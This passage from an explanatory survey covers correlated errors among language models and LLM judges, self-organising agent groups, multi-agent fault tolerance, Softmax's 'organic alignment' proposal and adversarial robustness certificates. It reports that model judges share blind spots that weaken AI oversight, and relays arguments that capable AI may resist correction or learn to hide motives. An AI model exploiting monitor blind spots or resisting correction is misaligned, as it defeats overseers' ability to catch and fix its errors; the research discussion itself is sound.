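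It is still unclear why models develop this way. Dropout was an early explanation, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model they had trained without it. They conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks parts of a network during training, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail. Patrawala and colleagues found no layer-by-layer correction in the GPT-2 and Phi families, which do use dropout, so self-repair and layer-by-layer correction may have different origins. The newer results make it more plausible that models cancel signals for some purpose in normal operation and that tolerance of damage is a by-product.

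### Separately written programs

Engineers faced the problem of shared faults long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Reliability calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

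On a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson thought it more likely that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

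Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got the same result. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and had them write programs in three languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, failures coincided on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

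Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests. Knight and Leveson similarly concluded from their own results that voting can be worth having, but that calculations that assume independence overstate its reliability.

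Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant components fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need to run about three billion tests without a failure.

### Different models, same mistakes

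*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a harder collection with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement above chance doesn't require a common origin, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did models with the same architecture.

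More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Accurate models agree often just because they are often right, so Goel and colleagues correct for this with

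$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option.) Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions agree about 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 87%, κ is about 0.3.

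Shared causes of failure affect AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

Models used together as judges tend to make errors on the same items, so a panel provides fewer independent judgements than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for ensembles, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent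 ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the majority vote and for the best single member. The first three rows are Kohli's, and the last comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

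| Test | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| Colombian law | 90.5 | 84.3 |

The comparison slightly understates the benefit of voting, because the best member is known only after the answers are marked. On the first test, the average judge scored 67.5%, so a panel still did better on average than a judge picked at random.

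Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated, yet all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions instead of an eighth. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar excess of shared failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. No vote among these models could therefore score above 94.8%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate it.

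Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. In general the shared rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

which is 4.2% for a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% for 0.26. These are the average correlations that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured within and across model families, using a simple classifier that read verdicts from the models' internal activity. In their data, crossing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly. In the example, halving each checker's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would cut the shared rate to 2.0%, so a more accurate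 checker can be worth more than a more different one. At equal quality, however, Chen found that varied ensembles did better than ones whose members made similar mistakes.

### Faults that redundancy hides

A redundant system can lose most of its protection before anyone notices. If three members each err independently once in 1,000 decisions, their majority vote errs about three times in a million. If one member breaks and is wrong every time, the vote is still right 99.8% of the time, and its users may see nothing unusual. If a second member then breaks the same way, the vote is always wrong.

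Language models can exhaust their capacity for self-repair in a similar way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, from a model with 410 million weights. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and other heads that normally suppress copied words did so less. By the tenth removal, these heads had almost stopped suppressing copied words, so they could compensate little further. The model's answers alone would not reveal how much capacity for self-repair remained.

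One remedy is to report disagreements between members instead of letting the majority silently override them. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Engineers can also test each member separately. Neither voting nor comparing outputs catches an error that all the members share, because their outputs then agree.

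Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

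Self-repair also makes ablation understate what a part does. The head in Rushing and Nanda's example adds 0.5 to a score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that ablation can mislead even without self-repair. If a model answers yes when a total exceeds 1, and two parts each add 3, the answer stays the same when either part is removed. Each part therefore looks dispensable, even though removing both changes the answer.

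In safety work, a test can therefore miss a part that contributes to a dangerous ability. Rushing and Nanda think the problem is milder for researchers who only want to find the most important parts, since repair is usually incomplete and a few parts matter far more than the rest. It is more serious for anyone who needs to know that no other part can perform the same function.

Removing parts in combination reveals more than removing them one at a time, but even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form nearly half a million groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by first removing the heads known to do a job, then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. In a test on eight known backup heads, removing heads one at a time from the intact model ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the main heads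 already removed, the figure was 94%.

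## Self-organisation among language-model agents

Language models can work as agents, which use tools and act over many steps. Unlike the models on a voting panel, which answer separately and have their answers counted by a program, agents in a group can read one another's work and divide a job between them. Many groups are structured like a company, with a manager that assigns tasks or with fixed roles such as programmer and tester. In a self-organising group, the agents choose their own roles. How well this works depends largely on what information each agent receives.

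### Choosing roles without a manager

A language-model agent gets all its information about the rest of its group from the messages in its prompt. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four rules for passing these messages in groups of eight agents, all running GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were complex business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system or resolving a conflict between its chief executive, lawyers and finance chief. Another model rated each solution's accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness from 1 to 4. The score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

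| Rule | What an agent sees before it starts work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role that one coordinating agent has given it | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others say they intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles that everyone took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

In a sequential group, each agent reads what the earlier ones have produced, then picks a role or stays out. If the first two have covered the law and the budget, the third can see that security is missing. In a shared group, all the agents choose at once, so several often take the same role. The groups with the most freedom did worst, and the best groups were only partly self-organised, because Dochkina fixed the order in which the agents worked.

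The sequential rule also beat the coordinator when groups had 16 agents and stronger models. Groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14 marks out of 16 (0.875) with the sequential rule and about 12.3 (0.767) with the coordinator. The sequential rule improved the scores of groups running on DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 by about 12%.

Most of the sequential group's advantage probably comes from seeing finished work. Agents under the coordinator worked in parallel and could not read one another's results, so comparing the two groups does not show whether agents do better when they choose their own roles. In a separate comparison of eight agents, free choice of roles raised Claude's score only from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. The scores also depend on a model's judgement, and Dochkina warns that model judges may prefer longer answers.

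The agents did not settle into stable roles. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names over the experiments, although some of these names may describe the same job. On easy tasks, groups of 64 and 256 agents scored almost the same (0.964 and 0.967), and about 45% of the agents in the larger groups did nothing.

### When a group does better than one agent

Dochkina compared groups only with other groups. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also included single agents, and tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave every arrangement the same tools and matched the total number of steps. In independent groups, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In centralised groups, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, while in decentralised groups the agents debated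 until they agreed. The table shows how far each type of group's average score was above or below a single agent's.

| Task | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Planning in Minecraft, a building game, divides poorly. A single agent crafts a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and spent much of its budget on messages about both. On a fifth set of tasks, repairing software, every type of group did 2% to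 15% worse than a single agent.

Adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Single agents have improved greatly since these tests, so such groups probably help with fewer of these tasks today. Decentralised groups beat centralised ones on three of the four tasks in the table, but the margin was usually smaller than the difference between a task that suited groups and one that didn't.

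### Conventions and measured coordination

Agents that repeatedly face the same situation can settle on a convention, in which each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates this with an online poll. Everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives, and otherwise only those who pressed red do. Among 100 people, ten blue votes lead to ten deaths, 49 lead to 49 deaths and 51 lead to none. If people play repeatedly and know that red usually wins, it is sensible to press red, and if they know that blue usually wins, they can safely press blue. Both conventions are attractors, and the group's history determines which one it reaches. The death toll can be highest when the group is almost evenly split and nobody can predict what the others will press.

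A group can look coordinated when its members are only similar. To distinguish the two, Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game in which ten agents each name a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 203, ten agents that all say 20 reach 200, and if they all then say 21 they reach 210. Agents that all give the same number can only reach multiples of ten, so to succeed they have to behave differently from one another.

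One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole group predicts its own next result with how well the individual agents predict it:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

V is the group's error in a round, X is one agent's guess, and I is mutual information, or how many bits of information one quantity gives about another. Suppose two agents each guess 0 or 1 at random, and their next total is too high exactly when their guesses differed. Neither guess alone gives any information about the next result. The total determines that result, because the total is 1 only when the guesses differ, so S is one bit. If ten agents instead all carry the same bit of information, the sum counts it ten times and S is −9 bits. A negative score therefore does not rule out coordination.

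Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added an invented personality for each agent, and the third also told the agents to think about what the others might do. He compared the results with shuffled records that broke the links between agents. With each prompt, the pooled groups had significantly more joint information than the shuffled records. But only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence depends on pooling many groups.

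A second measure tested how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. It was close to zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the last. The personalities also made the agents' behaviour more varied, and thinking about the others increased these differences. Riedl suggests that small initial differences grow into stable roles as agents adjust to the shared history of results. But the guesses of three agents predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so there was no sign of more complex teamwork.

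Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so the coordination Riedl measured was not necessarily useful. Groups did better when their agents both shared information and contributed something different, but neither was enough alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that human groups show the same pattern. Riedl's main results come from one small game, chosen because it requires agents to differ, and he did not test whether ten agents play it better than one.

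### Faulty members and lost messages

In Dochkina's tests with 32 agents, quality recovered within one round after she removed a random agent, removed a well-connected one or replaced the model behind a quarter of the agents. She ran these tests with other coordination schemes, so the results do not show how the sequential groups would cope. Agents that mislead the others can do more harm than missing agents, as altered cells did in cellular automata.

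Two studies of faults in multi-agent systems seem to disagree about how well hierarchies tolerate them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made agents faulty or inserted errors into their messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical groups, 10.5 in flat groups and 23.7 in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested five communication faults. Flat groups still completed 53.0% of tasks, while hierarchies and chains completed about 3%.

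The two studies tested different kinds of hierarchy. In the earlier one, the top agent compared several answers to the same question, so it could reject a bad one. In the later one, the evidence had only one route through the hierarchy, and a fault on that route stopped it from arriving. The flat group had a second, direct route, which helped only if the evidence was sound before the routes split, because otherwise both carried the same fault. The number of separate routes seems to matter more than whether an agent is in charge. Separate routes also help less if their agents run on the same model and share its errors.

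An extra route does little to prevent silent failures, which nobody notices. In the runs of *When Messages Go Wrong* where detection could be checked, flat groups failed 32.1% of the time and hierarchies 94.7%, but 51.6% of the flat groups' failures were silent, compared with 18.1% of the hierarchies'. Both therefore failed silently in about 17% of these runs, and the failures that the flat groups avoided were mainly ones that somebody could have caught anyway.

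Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised groups only 4.4-fold, because an orchestrator can stop a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, so if a single agent failed half the time, a group would fail 55% to 65% of the time. Attackers can exploit the same trust between agents that lets accidental errors spread.

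### Alignment that grows among agents

In all these experiments, a person gave the group its goal. Softmax, a small San Francisco company, proposes that agents could learn to share goals as well as work. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded the company, according to *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*. They call the idea organic alignment and model it on the body, where liver and muscle cells do different jobs but all depend on the organism's survival.

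Softmax's 2025 mission statement, *scaling alignment*, proposes training AI agents to care about the groups they belong to. The usual approach is to make an AI system obey a person or a set of rules. The statement argues that this fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and that a more capable system is more likely to be right in those cases. Control therefore works best on weak systems, which need it least. An agent that cares about its group should instead get better at cooperating as it becomes more capable. Softmax plans to train agents in small groups, treat each successful group as a larger agent, and repeat the process until the agents can form such groups with people.

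Many safety researchers want an AI that follows a precise specification and remains corrigible, that is, open to correction and shutdown. A critic in the discussion of *Alignment first, intelligence later* objects that Softmax's approach could not produce one. A defender agrees about the specification and says this is intentional, arguing that any fixed specification will eventually fail to fit some situation and that a perfectly obedient AI would also carry out its owner's mistakes. But people can repair a bad specification if the system accepts correction, and a system that has settled on the wrong shared goal may resist it.

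Softmax's early experiments borrowed from the biology of families. In the talk *Metta Learning*, Bloomin describes agents that receive part of one another's rewards, an idea based on kin selection. According to that theory, evolution favours helping a relative when

$$rb > c$$

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related. If helping costs 1 and brings the relative 3, r has to be above one third. For full siblings r is one half, so helping pays. For agents, the designer chooses r by deciding how much of its partner's reward each agent receives.

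There is little public evidence that this produces lasting cooperation. Metta AI, the project's open code, provides grid worlds for studying kinship and shared rewards. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a game in which agents can communicate only by moving and showing simple symbols, and must learn what these mean to their team-mates. The benchmark places agents in random teams and measures whose teams do better than expected, but the description includes no results. Softmax has since retired *cogames*, the game's software package, and now runs leagues in which people and their coding agents compete. None of the eight pieces in Softmax's *Essays and research* is described as an experiment.

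The comparison with cells is also weaker than it looks. Cells in one body descend from the same fertilised egg, so their relatedness, r, is close to 1, and most of them can pass on their genes only through the body's eggs or sperm. Copies of one language model are just as similar, and Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites early work in which signals of similarity led models to cooperate. But a developer can delete one copy and keep another, and copies with different instructions can work against each other. Agents that reproduced and varied would diverge further. A commenter on *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* also observes that evolution cannot design anything from the top down, so its reliance on organic alignment does not show that organic alignment is the better method.

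The cells in a body share genes and a fate, yet some still become cancerous and multiply at the body's expense. Shear accepts this, and says that organic alignment tends to fail like a cancer and hierarchical alignment like a coup. He regards an AI that tries to grow without limit as already cancerous, and thinks a group of agents would need an immune system to stop it. His critic replies that an immune system gives a false sense of security if attacking is much easier than defending. Agarwal, writing for Softmax, concedes that agents trained alongside others might learn to hide their motives, and that groups might settle into patterns that are hard to change.

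The most serious objection is that a group can cooperate well and still harm those outside it. Agarwal's examples include slavery and factory farming, both practised by societies whose members cooperate closely. Another commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* worries that well-aligned AIs might see humans as parasites. Softmax's argument relies on the members of a group needing one another, as liver and muscle cells do, but capable AI agents may not always need the people who rely on them. Softmax plans to add human players to its benchmark, which could show whether agents learn to work with people. However, a team score would not show whether the agents still protect people who no longer help the team win.

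## What robustness guarantees cover

Dochkina's groups of agents recovered after losing a random member, but they might not recover if an opponent chose which member to remove. The evidence for most cultivated systems is limited in the same way. Researchers usually try a sample of perturbations and find that the system keeps working. The evidence is stronger if they search for the most damaging perturbation and the system survives that too. The strongest claim is a certificate, which rules out failure for every perturbation within a stated bound.

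### Samples, searches and proofs

If a system survives 1,000 random perturbations, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of perturbations of that kind, but an attacker needs only one failure. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 1 or −1, adds the results, and answers according to whether the total is above zero. If we change every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 1. If each change instead matches the sign of the pixel's weight, the total moves by 100. Random testing would almost never produce such a change.

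Tests of neural cellular automata still rely mostly on sampled perturbations. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) removes a random block of pixels from an emoji, adds noise to 10% or 25% of the pixels, or deletes 100 or 500 scattered pixels. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review with its own experiments, also measures recovery from removed cells and random alterations.

Some automata have been tested by searching for a weakness, and the search usually found one. Such a search produced the altered cells that hijacked digits and lizards. In *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata*, Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2020) trained automata to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to a cat or dog. Their best version kept its answer stable for hundreds of steps beyond the training target and adjusted when the photograph changed. They then cut the animal out of a photograph,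 filled the hole with plain grey and used gradients to search for a pattern to put there. The automaton marked a large part of the hole as a pet although no animal was visible, so its stability over time did not protect it from an image chosen to fool it.

None of the automata, grown networks, archives or agent groups described so far came with a certificate.

### Training against the worst change

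Adversarial training builds the search into training. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For each input x with correct answer y, the inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss ℓ. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed input. Sharpness-aware minimisation has the same form, but its inner part changes the weights instead of the input.

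Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, limits each pixel's total change to ε, and repeats. With ε = 0.03 and steps of 0.01, a pixel at 0.50 can reach 0.53 after three steps and go no further.

A network that survives one search for adversarial inputs may still fail against a better one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, called adversarial training the most successful of the defences that lack a proof, but pointed out that its success shows only that a specific attack found no such input. Stronger attacks had already broken many other defences that looked sound when proposed.

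### A certificate from a noisy vote

Randomised smoothing gives a proof for a classifier of any size. Other researchers had introduced it with looser guarantees, which Cohen and colleagues tightened. To classify an image, the program makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the top answer wins a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up a share p_B, no change to the image shorter than

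$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the copies that get a different answer lie on the side the cloud moves towards. With two possible answers, the top answer's share then falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ) after a move of length d. The share is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues proved that the two shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

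In practice the program has to estimate the shares, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the strongest conclusion at 99.9% confidence is that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to about 1.23, however robust the classifier is.

The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier gets right and can certify at the given radius.

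| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

Larger radii need more noise, which hides more of the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that later work improved on these figures, partly by combining smoothing with adversarial training. It also describes extensions to regions of other shapes and results showing limits on what smoothing can achieve.

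The radius is a distance in input space, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 brightness levels out of 255 in one pixel, or 16 levels in each of 100 pixels. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, each value can change by less than half a level. Darkening the same image by ten levels throughout is a change of about 15, far outside the certified radius, although a person would hardly notice it.

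The certificate also does not depend on whether the classifier's answer is right. If the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a diseased patient's scan "healthy", that wrong answer gets the same radius of 0.64. A classifier that answers "healthy" to everything has an unlimited radius. Certified accuracy excludes such errors only because the testers already know the right answers, which a deployed classifier does not have to check against.

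The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the weights, though the same mathematics could give a separate one for them. Cohen and colleagues' proof needs no assumptions about the classifier, so it would also work for a vote among copies of a network with noise added to their weights. With the noise of σ = 0.02 used for Lehman and colleagues' walkers, and the same vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius would be about 0.026, whereas the random changes to a network of the walkers' size have a length of about 8.2. So a system that tolerates long random changes may have a guarantee only against very short deliberately chosen ones, and that guarantee would cover the vote rather than the single network to which the noise is added.

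Neither image nor language models are reliably robust to attack. In October 2025, Walter, Adilova and colleagues still described neural networks, including large language models, as "notoriously brittle" under small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs (*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*). They also tried to derive a guarantee for image classifiers from the flatness of the loss with respect to the weights, but that guarantee was found in 2026 to be invalid. Robustness certificates are harder even to state for text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can.

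### From flat weights to stable answers

The hope behind that guarantee was that robustness to changed weights might bring robustness to changed inputs. This holds for a single multiplication. With a weight of 2 and an input of 3, raising either by 10% changes the product from 6 to 6.6. So if a small percentage change in the weight hardly affects the loss, the same percentage change in the input hardly affects it either.

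In a deep network the link holds only close to the inputs where somebody measured the flatness. Walter and colleagues derived a formula for sharpness, the opposite of flatness, in a classifier's last layer:

$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2 \,\lVert\phi\rVert^2 \sum_j \hat y_j\,(1-\hat y_j)$$

where w is the layer's weights, φ the activities that enter it and ŷ_j the probability that the network gives to class j. For two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. The right answer appears nowhere in the formula, so being confidently wrong looks as flat as being confidently right. Walter and colleagues found that attacks often push an image through a sharp region into a large flat one, where the network is sure of a wrong answer. An engineer who used flatness to detect attacks could therefore pass the successful ones as safe.

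Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that the guarantee is wrong because it leaves out the slopes of the individual examples' losses. At the minimum of the average loss, these slopes cancel, but each one need not be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs of 1, two labelled class 1 and one labelled class 0. The average loss is lowest when the classifier gives class 1 a probability of two-thirds. The loss then has a slope, with respect to the weight, of −1/3 for each class 1 example and 2/3 for the class 0 example. Moving one class 1 input from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, over 210 times what the guarantee allows.

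Leaving out the slope matters in trained networks too. Opazo changed the activities entering the last layer of five CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 2,048 images. In every case, changes of up to 0.3% of the activities' length raised the loss by more than the curvature term predicted. Opazo's corrected bound, which includes the slope, held throughout, but it covers only changes to those activities. To turn it into a guarantee about images, engineers would also have to prove a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change to an image.

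Training experiments also show that robustness to changed inputs and robustness to changed weights can compete. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) combined adversarial training with deliberate changes to the weights. Small weight changes improved robustness to attacked inputs somewhat, but large ones reduced it considerably, apparently because withstanding them took up capacity in the network. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) trained small digit classifiers against either changed inputs or changed weights, then attacked both at once. Each classifier was at least about as vulnerable as an ordinary one to the kind of change it had not trained on. Training with penalties for both kinds of change did better, so a network can have both kinds of robustness if it is trained for both.

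### Repair rules inside image classifiers

Damage repair sometimes carries over to new damage. *Attention-based Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) describes an automaton trained to clean up corrupted images. When its designers twice overwrote a patch half as wide and half as high as the grid with random values, it stayed stable without training on such damage, while a comparison model broke down. Variengien and colleagues found that their pole-balancing automaton, trained with noise and damage, could still work after permanently losing both cells that report the cart's position, but it did badly without the cells for the pole's angular speed. In these cases, repair carried over from one kind of sampled damage to another.

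In *AdaNCA*, Xu, Zhang and Süsstrunk tested whether the automata's methods also help against attacks. They inserted cellular automata between some of the layers of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information among all of them. In the automata, each patch exchanges information only with nearby patches, for a few steps. During training, random patches skipped updates and the number of steps varied. The automata added about 3% to the number of parameters and involved no adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of four transformers, in per cent, without and with the automata.

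| Transformer | Ordinary photographs | Attacked photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVT | 82.7 → 83.3 | 29.9 → 36.7 | 36.0 → 39.0 |
| FAN | 83.9 → 84.1 | 15.0 → 20.3 | 40.8 → 41.0 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 83.7 | 21.3 → 24.1 | 32.4 → 35.5 |
| ConViT | 82.4 → 83.2 | 21.2 → 29.2 | 35.7 → 39.1 |

The networks had trained on photographs, so the sketches were unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy improved in every column, and making Swin and ConViT larger in the ordinary way helped less. But the attack was weak, since it took only five steps and could change each pixel value by at most 1, apparently out of 255. Even so, the best network got nearly two-thirds of the attacked photographs wrong.

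It is less clear how much of the gain comes from self-organisation. On a smaller task, Xu and colleagues found that a transformer under attack kept 12.3% of its ordinary accuracy without an automaton and 22.4% with one. It kept 19.0% when they replaced the automaton's repeated local rule with a series of separately trained local layers, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on applying one rule repeatedly.

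The method also failed in two conditions. An automaton trained to run for three to five steps gave no meaningful results at six, so it had not learned a stable attractor of the kind that keeps a lizard intact. Adding automata to a finished Swin transformer and training only them lowered its score against a stronger attack from 15.6% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning the whole network with them gave 19.9%, which was still below the 25.1% scored by a transformer trained with automata from the start.

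Xu and colleagues switched off the random skipping before they attacked the networks. In a test where they left it on, accuracy under attack rose from 9.5% to about 10.7%, but they do not count this as added robustness. Random updates add noise to the gradients that an attacker uses, which weakens the attack without making the network more robust. The same caution applies to any automaton attacked with its random timing left on.

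### Robust yet fragile

A defence can also create new weaknesses. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* argues that systems tuned for high performance under expected disturbances become very sensitive to unexpected ones and to flaws in their own design. Their model is a forest on a grid, where a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after a spark, so a good design leaves gaps as firebreaks, mostly where sparks are likely.

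Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees, 90% of sparks land in the western half, and there are enough firebreaks to divide the forest into eight blocks. With four equal blocks in each half, the average fire burns 125 trees. The best arrangement for these conditions has six blocks in the west and two in the east, which reduces the average to 100. But if the weather changes in a way the designers didn't expect and 90% of sparks land in the east, the average fire burns 233 trees with this arrangement and still 125 with the even one.

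Carlson and Doyle also built forests step by step, adding each tree where it raised the expected yield most, in a process they compare to natural selection. On a 32 × 32 grid, more than 90% of sites still held trees after an average fire. But a single tree growing in a firebreak could let a fire through, whereas small changes made no difference to a randomly planted forest.

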